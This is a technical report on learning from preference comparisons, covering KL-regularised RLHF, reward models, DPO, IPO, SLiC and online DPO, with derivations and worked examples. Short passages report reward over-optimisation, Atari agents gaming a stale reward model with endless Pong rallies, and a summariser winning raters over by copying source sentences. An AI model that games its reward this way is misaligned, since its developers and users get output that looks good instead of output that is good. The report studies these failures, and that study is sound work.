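# KL-regularised RLHF and other ways of learning from preference feedback: assumptions, trade-offs and failures

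## What is KL-regularised RLHF, and which other methods learn from the same comparisons?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements about which of its responses are better. Raters pick the better of two responses to the same prompt. Developers fit a separate network, the reward model, to those picks so that it can score any response. They then train the language model by trial and error to write responses that score highly, with a penalty for straying too far from the model they started with. The usual measure of straying is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, hence "KL-regularised".

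OpenAI used this method to train InstructGPT, its 2022 instruction-following model, and Raheja and Pochhi (2026) call the method canonical in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*. It now has many rivals, most of which learn from the same kind of data. Lambert (2025) observes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people use "RLHF" for several overlapping techniques, although strictly it is one kind of preference fine-tuning among others. From here on, this report uses "RLHF" only in its strict sense, for the two-stage method with a separate reward model and a KL penalty.

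### From comparisons to a reward model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$. It builds the response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by acting and receiving a numerical reward, researchers call a rule for choosing actions a policy. The language model is therefore a policy, written $\pi(y\mid x)$. Developers usually begin with a policy already fine-tuned to imitate good answers and keep a frozen copy of it, called the reference policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$.

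A comparison consists of a prompt, two responses and a rater's choice between them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives a real example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many chatbots. The prompt asks who the South African president is. One model answered only "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change, so the user should check. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer. The data do not record whether the rater chose it for its correctness, its caution or just its length.

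Why not ask for marks out of ten? Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, tried absolute scores early on and found that people could not make fine distinctions consistently. Comparisons are noisy too. When the paper's own authors each picked the best of four responses, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, against 25% for random guessing. So a method that learns from comparisons needs some assumption about how quality turns into choices, and the standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and makes the chance of winning depend on the difference:

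$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A reward lead of 1 gives a response a 73% chance of winning, a lead of 2 gives 88% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. The Elo rating system in chess works on the same principle. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) takes an explanation of the formula from economics, in which the rater perceives each response's reward plus some random error and picks the response with the larger sum. If the errors are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, which is skewed, this gives exactly the logistic formula.

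Some papers multiply the reward difference by a factor $s$, the choice sharpness, which is large when raters almost always pick the better response. Comparisons alone cannot separate $s$ from the scale of the rewards, so papers commonly set $s=1$ and include its effect in that scale. Comparisons also cannot determine the rewards' overall level, because adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves the reward differences, and therefore the predictions, unchanged.

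The formula turns the fitting of a reward model into ordinary classification. Write $y_w$ for the response that won and $y_l$ for the one that lost. Developers choose the reward model's parameters to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

where the average runs over the collected comparisons. A reward model that scores the winner 2 points above the loser incurs a loss of 0.13 on that pair; one that puts it 2 points below incurs 2.13. The network itself is usually a pretrained language model whose final layer, the one that predicts the next token, has made way for a layer that outputs a single number.

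### The penalty and the best possible policy

With a reward model in hand, developers could simply train the policy for the highest expected score. The best policy would then give the top-scoring response every time, however odd that response was and however little evidence lay behind its score. The penalty is there to stop this. For a given prompt, the KL divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is

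$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The KL divergence is the average logarithm of how many times likelier a response is under the trained policy than under the reference, taken over responses sampled from the trained policy. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric, because the average is over the trained policy's responses. A response that the policy has stopped producing therefore adds nothing directly, while one that it has made much more common adds a lot.

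RLHF maximises expected reward minus $\beta$ times this divergence, averaged over prompts:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The objective has an exact solution, and the derivation is short. Both terms are averages over responses from $\pi$, so they fit into a single sum:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}.$$

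This already looks like a KL divergence, except that the terms in the denominator do not add up to one over all responses. Call their total $Z(x)$ and divide by it, which gives a proper probability distribution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The objective then becomes $J(\pi) = -\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) + \beta\log Z(x)$, as given in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026). Only the first term depends on $\pi$. It reaches its maximum of zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum.

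Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference policy gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 3. At $\beta=1$ the weights $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$ are 0.5, 1.09 and 2.01. They sum to $Z=3.60$, and dividing each weight by $Z$ gives the second row below.

| Policy | A | B | C | Expected reward | KL from reference (nats) |
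|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 1.98 | 0.70 |
| Optimum at β = 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.92 | 2.83 | 1.88 |

Halving $\beta$ has the same effect on the optimum as doubling every reward, and here it is enough to make C nearly certain. A value of $\beta$ therefore means little unless we know the scale of the rewards. The optimum also always depends on the reference policy. At $\beta=1$, the rewards multiply C's probability relative to B's by $e^2\approx 7.4$, but C started at a quarter of B's probability, so it ends up less than twice as likely. If $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ gives a response zero probability, that probability stays at zero whatever the reward. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) treats the optimum as a generalised Bayesian update, with $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ as the prior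 and $e^{r/\beta}$ in place of the evidence. The reward need not come from people, and the same objective applies when a program checks whether an answer is correct.

For a real language model, nobody can compute $Z(x)$, because the sum runs over every possible text. Developers instead use reinforcement learning to approximate $\pi^*$. They sample responses from the current policy, score each with $r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$, and adjust the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. The usual algorithm has been proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far each update can move the policy. Ziegler and colleagues tested how close this gets to $\pi^*$ on a task with a known reward, where they could estimate the optimum by drawing many samples from the starting model and reweighting them by $e^{r/\beta}$. After two million training episodes,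 the policy still earned clearly less reward than the optimum at the same KL, though longer training closed most of the gap.

### Early history

Learning from human comparisons predates the KL penalty. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots by having people compare clips of behaviour one or two seconds long. Others had learned from rankings before, but this work made the approach succeed with deep networks and a few hours of human time. The reward model applied the Bradley-Terry formula to the summed reward of each clip, with an added assumption that raters answer at random 10% of the time, because people make some mistakes however obvious the choice. With 700 human comparisons, the robots nearly matched systems trained on the true reward. About 900 comparisons, which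 took less than an hour, taught a one-legged robot to do backflips, a task with no existing reward function. There was no KL penalty because the policies started from random behaviour, so there was no reference worth staying near. Instead, a steady supply of new comparisons of the policy's latest behaviour kept the reward model accurate. When the researchers gathered all the comparisons at the start, some agents learned to play endless rallies in Pong, avoiding the loss of points without trying to score.

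Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI brought the approach to language models, using a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. They took the KL penalty from earlier work by Jaques and colleagues. A pretrained model already writes fluent text, and training on reward alone can destroy that. They argued that the penalty also keeps the policy's output varied and keeps the policy within the range where the reward model is valid. In their story-continuation tasks, raters judged only style, so the penalty had to preserve coherence and relevance. Raters chose the best of four responses, which requires extending the Bradley-Terry formula to more than two options. About 5,000 such choices were enough to change the style of a continuation; for summarisation they used 60,000. In some runs they adjusted $\beta$ during training to reach a set divergence, 10 nats for cheerful continuations and 6 for vividly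 descriptive ones.

### What the alternatives change

Surveys sort the later methods in different ways. Raheja and Pochhi sort them by the assumed preference model, the form of regularisation and the source of the data. A fourth criterion, where the reward is stored, is also useful because it is the most visible difference between RLHF and its best-known alternative.

- Where the reward is stored: direct methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*, have no separate reward model and train the policy itself with a classification loss on the comparisons.
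- The assumed model of choice: some methods replace the Bradley-Terry formula with richer models of ranked choice, as *Beyond Pairwise* (2025) does with models from economics and operations research, while Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) gives up the single score and looks for a policy that no rival beats on average.
- The penalty: the KL divergence can give way to another measure of distance, or the reference policy can go altogether, as in SimPO, which scores a response by its average log-probability per token and asks for a fixed margin between winner and loser.
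- How comparisons are gathered: online variants collect new labels on the current policy's responses, and HyPO, a hybrid that *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) takes as a model for its own design, keeps a fixed set of comparisons and uses fresh, unlabelled responses only to estimate the KL term.

Developers can combine these choices fairly freely. For example, SimPO changes both the penalty and where the reward is represented, and DPO can run in rounds with new comparisons each time.

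RLHF can be called online or offline, depending on whether the term describes the responses or the preference labels. Its second stage always samples new responses from the current policy, but the comparisons used to train the reward model may be months old. *VRM* (2026) therefore classes the InstructGPT recipe as online alignment, whereas *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* (2025) cites the same work as the offline setting. The two papers use the terms differently but agree about what OpenAI did.

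### Three ways to score a policy

Whether one method beats another depends on the measure, and there are at least three. The true reward is the hidden score that, under the Bradley-Terry assumption, produced the raters' choices. The learned reward is the reward model's estimate of the true reward. The regularised objective is either reward minus the KL penalty. These measures can disagree completely. Suppose that in the example above the reward model is right about A and B but gives C a reward of 3 when its true reward is −1.

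| Policy | True reward | Learned reward | Learned reward minus KL penalty (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | **0.30** | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Optimum at β = 1 | −0.26 | 1.98 | **1.28** |
| Optimum at β = 0.5 | −0.85 | **2.83** | 0.95 |

A different policy is best in each column. The untrained policy has the highest true reward, and true reward falls as training optimises the learned reward more strongly, a pattern known as over-optimisation.

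The research literature has the same ambiguity. Theorists who study fixed comparisons often measure how much true reward a method loses, without the penalty, while those who study online feedback usually include it, as *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* notes in choosing its own goals. A guarantee of one kind does not translate directly into the other. Experimenters have a more basic problem because they cannot observe a real rater's true reward. They can use a program as the rater, as Rafailov and colleagues did in one test, where an existing sentiment classifier generated the preferences and could then grade the results exactly. Or they can ask people, or another language model, which policy's responses they prefer, and report the win rate.

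A win rate measures quality only as well as the raters judge it. In the summarisation experiments of Ziegler and colleagues, raters preferred the trained model's summaries to ones written by people 96% of the time on Reddit posts and 84% on news articles, although the model had mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the source. The researchers suspected that some raters were checking for copied text as a quick test of accuracy. They warned that evaluating a model with the same pool of people who trained it shows that it has fitted their judgements, which may not be the judgements its developers wanted.

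## How can comparisons train a model without a separate reward model?

In two-stage RLHF, the comparisons affect the policy only through the reward model's scores. Rafailov and colleagues based DPO on the observation that the formula for the best policy can be inverted to find the rewards for which any given policy would be optimal. Developers can therefore fit the policy directly to the comparisons, using the same classification loss that normally fits the reward model.

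### Deriving DPO

The derivation starts from the optimum of the regularised objective, $\pi^*(y\mid x)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}/Z(x)$. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The first term is the implicit reward, written $\hat r(x,y)$ from here on. The second contains $Z(x)$, which nobody can compute, but it depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, so $\beta\log Z(x)$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels:

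$$r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

Now replace the unknown $\pi^*$ with the policy $\pi$ in training, and put this difference into the loss for reward models. The result is the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

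For each comparison this takes four numbers: the log-probabilities of the winner and the loser under the policy and under the reference.

The earlier example with three responses, where $\beta=1$ and $\log Z=1.28$, confirms the algebra.

| Response | Reward | Reference probability | Optimal probability | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.50 | 0.139 | −1.28 |
| B | 1 | 0.40 | 0.302 | −0.28 |
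| C | 3 | 0.10 | 0.559 | 1.72 |

Each implicit reward is 1.28 below the original reward. The differences between B and A and between C and B are still exactly 1 and 2, so the predicted choices are the same. At $\beta=0.5$, the optimum gives C a probability of 0.92, and the implicit rewards for A, B and C become −1.89, −0.89 and 1.11, which are again 1 and 2 apart.

Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, every reward function matches some implicit reward up to a constant for each prompt, so writing the reward this way does not rule any out. The form fixes that constant because the probabilities of all responses must sum to one. A policy that raises one response's implicit reward therefore has to lower another's, whereas a separate reward model can raise one response's score without changing the rest. The implicit reward also depends heavily on the reference, and Raheja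 and Pochhi note that it is undefined where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is zero and poorly calibrated where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is small.

Training without a reward network still assumes that each response has a single score. Score differences around any three responses must then sum to zero, for example 1 from A to B, 2 from B to C and −3 from C back to A. If raters prefer B to A, C to B and C to A, each 73% of the time, their ranking is consistent, but the log-odds around the same loop are 1, 1 and −1, and no set of scores has these differences. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) showed in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* that a larger network cannot remove this error, because the error comes from the form of the model.

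### What one training step does to a pair

The gradient of the DPO loss is

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l)-\hat r(x,y_w)\big)\big(\nabla\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

A step down this gradient raises the winner's log-probability and lowers the loser's, and the factor in front scales both changes. Training starts with the policy equal to the reference, so both implicit rewards are zero and the factor is 0.5. If the winner's implicit reward is later 2 higher than the loser's, the factor shrinks to 0.12, and if it is 2 lower, the factor grows to 0.88. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs that the implicit reward ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found this weighting important, because a version without it could make the model's text degenerate.

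The DPO loss can be low even when the policy still writes the loser more often than the winner. A positive gap between the implicit rewards means only that the winner has become more likely relative to the loser than it was under the reference. If C's reward in the example were 2 instead of 3, raters would prefer it to B 73% of the time, but the optimal policy would still write C only 0.68 times as often as B, up from 0.25 times. The KL penalty is meant to have this effect. Wills and colleagues propose the name "contextual preference accuracy" for what the loss does control, which is how often training makes the response that raters prefer more likely relative to the other.

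The gap can also grow while both responses lose probability. If the winner's probability halves and the loser's falls to a tenth of its original value, the gap widens by 1.6 at $\beta=1$, and the lost probability goes to responses outside the pair. Lambert calls this preference displacement and says its practical effect is not well known.

### DPO, IPO and SLiC as one family

The change of variables does not require the logistic loss. Let $g=\hat r(x,y_w)-\hat r(x,y_l)$ be the implicit reward gap on a pair. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) applies any standard binary classification loss to this gap. Three choices of loss give the existing methods DPO, identity preference optimisation (IPO) and sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC).

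| Method | Loss on the gap | at g = −1 | at g = 0 | at g = 1 | at g = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO (logistic) | log(1 + e^−g) | 1.31 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| IPO (squared) | (g − ½)² | 2.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 6.25 |
| SLiC (hinge) | max(0, 1 − g) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The three losses differ once the policy already favours the winner. The logistic loss keeps falling however wide the gap gets. The hinge loss stops falling when the gap reaches 1. The squared loss is smallest at a gap of ½, so training shrinks any gap larger than that.

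Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) adapted SLiC to human feedback in *SLiC-HF*, which came out slightly before DPO. Unlike the version in the table, theirs applied the hinge to plain log-probabilities, with no reference policy in the formula. To keep the model near its starting point, they added an ordinary imitation loss on good answers, which needs no second copy of the model. Earlier work on SLiC had also tried a KL penalty, which performed about the same. One SLiC-HF variant trained directly on the human comparisons. The other sampled eight summaries per document from the starting model and ranked them with a separately trained network, so some versions of SLiC still use a reward model.

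Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) proposed IPO in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* because they were worried about how DPO behaves when one response always beats another. The Bradley-Terry formula gives a winning probability of exactly 1 only if the reward gap is infinite. With an infinite gap, the optimal policy gives the losing response zero probability for every value of $\beta$, so the KL penalty no longer restrains the policy even though it is still in the objective.

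This matters even when raters' underlying preferences aren't unanimous. If raters would choose a response 80% of the time, three of them will all choose it about half the time, and a single rater's label is always one-sided. The problem also appears, in milder form, when preferences are well short of certain. On the log-odds scale that the Bradley-Terry model uses, going from a 98% to a 99% chance of winning is about as large a change as going from 50% to 67%.

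In theory, two-stage RLHF has the same optimum as DPO. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that the problem is less severe for two-stage RLHF in practice because developers regularise the reward model and never fit it perfectly, so its scores stay finite. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this accidental protection.

To fix this, IPO replaces the reward with the response's average probability of beating a response drawn from some comparison distribution $\mu$, and keeps the KL penalty. That average lies between 0 and 1, so the optimum can't multiply the reference policy's odds between two responses by more than $e^{1/\beta}$. With two responses, a uniform reference and a winner that always wins, IPO's optimum gives the winner 62% at $\beta=1$ and 99% at $\beta=0.1$. DPO moves towards 100% at both values. In the IPO paper's experiments, tiny policies over three responses, trained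 with each pair compared once, showed the same pattern. DPO became almost certain of the top response at every $\beta$ tried, while IPO stayed near the reference when $\beta$ was large. In a variant where one response never won, DPO drove its probability to zero.

These toy problems involve no language model, and I don't think they show that DPO collapses on real data. A language model cannot set the gap on each pair independently, and developers usually stop training long before the loss reaches its limit. Tang and colleagues, who extended the toy example to other losses, add that real preferences are almost never deterministic, and that the logistic loss behaves reasonably well when they aren't.

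IPO's reward is a win rate, so its optimum depends on which responses serve as opponents. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) makes this dependence explicit and separates the effect of the sampled pairs from that of the reference policy. IPO also does not guarantee that the trained policy will favour the winner over the loser. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that IPO's target log-ratio for a pair is the reference policy's log-ratio plus a fixed margin, which may be too small to overcome a reference that strongly favours the loser.

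The same $\beta$ also has quite different effects under different losses. In the three-response example, with Bradley-Terry raters and opponents drawn from the reference, IPO's optimum at $\beta=1$ gives C a probability of 0.14, compared with 0.56 for DPO. On a summarisation task, Tang and colleagues found that the squared loss did best at a $\beta$ of about 1 and most other losses at about 10, though the best results were similar across losses. Their squared loss is a version of IPO that sets the target at 1 and so doubles its $\beta$. A comparison of two of these methods at a single shared $\beta$ therefore provides little information about either.

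### Online DPO

The methods so far use a fixed set of comparisons. Online DPO uses the same loss as DPO but collects new comparisons during training. The developer samples two or more responses to each prompt from the current policy, gets a judgement of which is better, takes DPO steps on those pairs, and repeats. The judge can be a person, another language model or a reward model. IPO's loss can be used in the same loop, and *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) reports that online IPO is equivalent to Nash-MD, an algorithm for NLHF.

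Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, used a simple form of online DPO. They drew 25 responses per prompt, ranked them with a reward model, and kept the top and bottom responses as the winner and loser. They sampled only once, at the start of the round, whereas other implementations sample continuously. When a reward model is the judge, online DPO is a two-stage method that still needs the reward model but replaces PPO with the DPO loss.

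### When both routes lead to the same policy

DPO's derivation suggests that direct training and two-stage RLHF should end in the same place. Swamy and colleagues state precisely when they do. Their first theorem leaves out the reference policy and has the reinforcement learning stage maximise reward plus entropy, a measure of how varied the policy's output is. Their second restores the reference and the KL penalty, and concludes that the RLHF policy and the DPO policy are identical. Between the statement and the proof, the second theorem assumes the following:

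1. The two model classes express the same rewards. Every available reward model scores responses exactly as the log-probabilities of some available policy would, and the reverse.
2. Both methods fit the same comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss.
3. Every optimisation is exact, including the reinforcement learning.
4. Each optimisation has a unique solution. If there are several, the argument applies to whole sets of solutions.
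5. The reinforcement learning stage uses the true KL divergence, averaged over the policy's own responses, from the same reference that DPO uses.
6. The coefficient $\beta$ is 1. This is for convenience, since another value amounts to rescaling the rewards.
7. The policy class contains the policy that minimises the DPO loss over all possible policies, and also the one that minimises the same loss without the reference.

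The first theorem needs neither the matching reference in item 5 nor item 7.

In the proof, reward modelling and DPO minimise the same loss over the same set of reward functions, so the best reward model equals the implicit reward of the best DPO policy. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty then optimises for the policy closest, in KL divergence, to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r}/Z$. For this reward, that target is the best DPO policy. We assume this policy is in the class being optimised over, so it is the exact solution.

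The theorem does not require raters to follow the Bradley-Terry model, only that both methods use its loss. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues had already proved a similar result for arbitrary preferences, provided a best-fitting reward function exists and is finite. Tang and colleagues extend the equivalence to their whole family of losses, provided the reward model and the policy use the same one. The theorem also does not require many comparisons, or comparisons that cover the responses well.

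That second omission sounds stronger than it is. A small dataset leaves many reward functions tied for best because it has no information about responses outside it. The two methods then share a set of solutions, but the theorem doesn't determine which one each will find. Item 1 is more plausible than it looks, since developers often build both networks from the same pretrained model. I expect items 3 and 7 to fail most often with real language models, and where they fail, the two methods can produce different policies.

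### Why take the longer route?

Training a separate reward model helped in experiments by Swamy and colleagues and in several earlier ones. This is puzzling if training with and without a reward model leads to the same result, because the reward model adds no information about human judgement. Swamy and colleagues base this argument on the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory which states that processing data cannot add information about where the data came from. When a reward model trained on the comparisons labels new responses from the policy, those labels contain no human judgement that was not already in the comparisons, and may have lost some. Direct training uses the comparisons themselves.

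They considered two standard answers and found neither satisfactory. The first is that a system acting for itself can observe its mistakes and learn to recover from them, but a language model normally cannot take back a token it has written. The second is that rewards are simpler than policies and so take less data to learn. But developers commonly use reward models at least as large as the policy, so training one does not mean searching a smaller set of functions.

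I think the puzzle is real but narrower than it first appears. The inequality limits how much information the labels contain, but not how easily a particular network and training algorithm can extract it, and the paper's preferred explanation relies on this distinction. The inequality also applies only while the comparisons stay fixed. A reward model trained on additional data, or new human labels, can add information missing from the original dataset.

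### What each method needs

A practical reason to use direct methods is that they need less memory. PPO normally uses four networks: the policy, the reference, the reward model and a value network that predicts the reward a partly written response will earn. Zhao and colleagues point out that the reward and value networks can each be as large as the policy, and developers usually keep them in memory for speed, which limits the size of model they can train.

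Rafailov and colleagues show that subtracting $\beta\log Z(x)$ from the reward would make the learning signal less noisy without changing the optimum. PPO has to learn a substitute for this term, which is part of the reason it uses a value network. DPO doesn't need a substitute because the term cancels within each pair of responses.

| Method | Networks used while training the policy | Samples new responses? | Main things to tune |
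|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF with PPO | Policy, reference, reward model, value network | Yes | Reward model, β, PPO's settings |
| DPO or IPO | Policy, reference | No | β, learning rate |
| SLiC-HF, trained directly on comparisons | Policy | No | Margin, weight of the imitation loss |
| Online DPO | Policy, reference, usually an automated judge | Yes | β, learning rate, how often to resample |

DPO can train without keeping the reference model in memory. Its comparisons are fixed, so a developer can compute the reference model's log-probabilities once, store them and unload the model, which Lambert says halves peak memory. PPO cannot do this because it trains on newly generated responses. Generating them is also slow, since the model has to write each response token by token, whereas DPO only scores existing text.

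DPO still needs a suitable reference model, ideally the one that generated the responses in the dataset. When that model is unavailable, as with many public datasets, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune a model to imitate the winning responses and use it as $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. DPO is easier to tune than PPO, but it still needs some tuning. Lambert recalls that DPO took some months to catch on while people found suitable data and learning rates, which turned out to be surprisingly low. Swamy and colleagues settled on a learning rate for DPO ten times smaller than the one for their reward models.

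## When do the two-stage and the direct method end in different policies?

The equivalence theorem assumes that the policy class contains the best policy for the DPO loss. Real networks cannot represent every distribution over texts, and developers often restrict them further by training only some of the layers. *Unavoidable Learning Constraints Alter the Foundations of Direct Preference Optimization* points out that DPO's change of variables no longer holds under such training constraints. RLHF and DPO can then end in different policies, and which one does better depends on where the constraint is.

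Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, work out case by case when the two methods end in different policies. A reward model class is realisable if it contains the true reward, and a policy class is realisable if it contains the optimal policy $\pi^*$ for that reward. Otherwise the class is misspecified. To isolate the effect of misspecification, they assume raters who follow the Bradley-Terry model, unlimited comparisons of responses drawn from the reference policy, and perfect optimisation. They score each policy by its true reward minus the KL penalty, since both methods were designed for that objective.

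| | Reward class realisable | Reward class misspecified |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy class realisable** | Equal | DPO at least as good |
| **Policy class misspecified** | RLHF at least as good, and online DPO cannot always catch up | Either can win; equal if both classes express the same rewards |

### Why the weaker model matters

When the reward and policy classes are both realisable, the reward model recovers the true reward up to a constant, and reinforcement learning then finds $\pi^*$. $\pi^*$ also minimises the DPO loss, so both methods end in the same policy.

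A small example explains the other cases. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, the reference policy gives each a probability of 1/3, and the policy has one adjustable number, $\theta$:

$$\pi_\theta \propto (e^{\theta},\ e^{-\theta},\ 1).$$

Raising $\theta$ makes response 1 more likely and response 2 less likely. The implicit reward of response 3 is always halfway between those of responses 1 and 2. If the true rewards of responses 1, 2 and 3 are 1, 1 and 0, this policy class is misspecified, because it cannot give responses 1 and 2 the same implicit reward and response 3 a lower one.

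When DPO is trained on equal numbers of comparisons of each pair, it stays at $\theta=0$ for any $\beta$. Comparisons of 1 with 3 push $\theta$ up, comparisons of 2 with 3 push it down equally, and the evenly split comparisons of 1 with 2 hold it at 0. RLHF with a correct reward model and $\beta=0.1$ moves $\theta$ to about 10 or −10, so the policy almost always produces one of the two good responses. It scores 0.89 on the regularised objective, against 0.67 for DPO. At $\beta=1$, the KL penalty for this move would exceed the gain in reward, so RLHF also stays at the reference.

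The two methods can end in different policies when the limited set they both select from doesn't include $\pi^*$. RLHF selects the policy in that set closest to $\pi^*$ in KL divergence, while DPO selects the one whose implicit reward best predicts the raters' choices, and that policy can be a poor one. If the set includes $\pi^*$, then $\pi^*$ is best by both criteria.

New comparisons don't necessarily fix this. Shi and colleagues raised the rewards to 12, 12 and 0, set $\beta=1$ and restricted $\theta$ to between −2 and 2. They gave online DPO a sampler called PILAF, designed to make its training signal resemble that of RLHF. Online DPO still ended at $\theta=0$ with a score of 8.0, while RLHF moved $\theta$ to the limit of its range and scored 9.9. At $\theta=0$, PILAF samples the two pairs that contain response 3 equally often, so their opposing effects on $\theta$ still cancel.

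If the same restriction applies to the reward model instead of the policy, the reward model has to give response 3 a reward halfway between those of the other two. With true rewards of 1, 1 and 0, its best fit gives all three the same reward. Reinforcement learning then has no reward differences to optimise, so RLHF returns the reference policy, which scores 0.67 at $\beta=0.1$. DPO doesn't train a separate reward model, so it reaches $\pi^*$, which scores 0.96.

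### When both models are too weak

If the reward model and the policy can express exactly the same rewards, RLHF and offline DPO make the same error and end in the same policy, but online DPO can do better. When responses 1, 2 and 3 have true rewards of 24, 12 and 0 and $\beta=1$, RLHF and offline DPO learn a $\theta$ of about 0.76 from the fixed comparisons and score 15.6. Online DPO raises $\theta$ to its limit of 2 and scores 20.3. A third of the fixed comparisons are between responses 2 and 3. Raters prefer response 2, and the policy can only reflect that by lowering $\theta$, which makes response 1, the best response, less likely. As online DPO samples response 1 more often, pairs without it become rare and no longer keep $\theta$ low.

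This advantage comes from having new labels instead of old ones, since the RLHF in this example never updates its reward model on new responses. It doesn't show that direct training beats two-stage training.

If the two classes differ, either method can do better, but the proofs use rather contrived examples. In one, the reward class contains a single incorrect reward function that happens to push the policy in a useful direction, and RLHF scores 0.73 to DPO's 0.67. In another, the reward model is more flexible than the policy and exaggerates the reward gap, so RLHF moves $\theta$ too far and does worse than DPO, though only by about 0.000005 on a scale where the best response has a reward of 1. The examples prove that no general ranking exists, but they do not show how large the differences are in practice.

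Shi and colleagues draw the general principle that the method with the better estimate of the reward ends in the better policy. But "better" can't just mean a closer fit to the comparisons. In the exaggerated-gap example, the reward model predicts raters' choices more accurately than any available policy's implicit reward, yet RLHF still ends in the worse policy.

Real language models probably belong in this last group, since neither the reward model nor the policy is likely to be able to represent its target function exactly. Size alone doesn't show which of the two is weaker. InstructGPT's policy had 175 billion parameters and its reward model had 6 billion, but the policy also had a harder function to represent.

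### Does a poor reference policy separate the methods?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue for a different condition, that the methods are equivalent only if the RLHF optimum gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. The condition fails when the reference strongly favours the worse response, because the KL penalty preserves that preference. According to their theorem, DPO then optimises a different objective and can settle on a policy that still favours the worse response.

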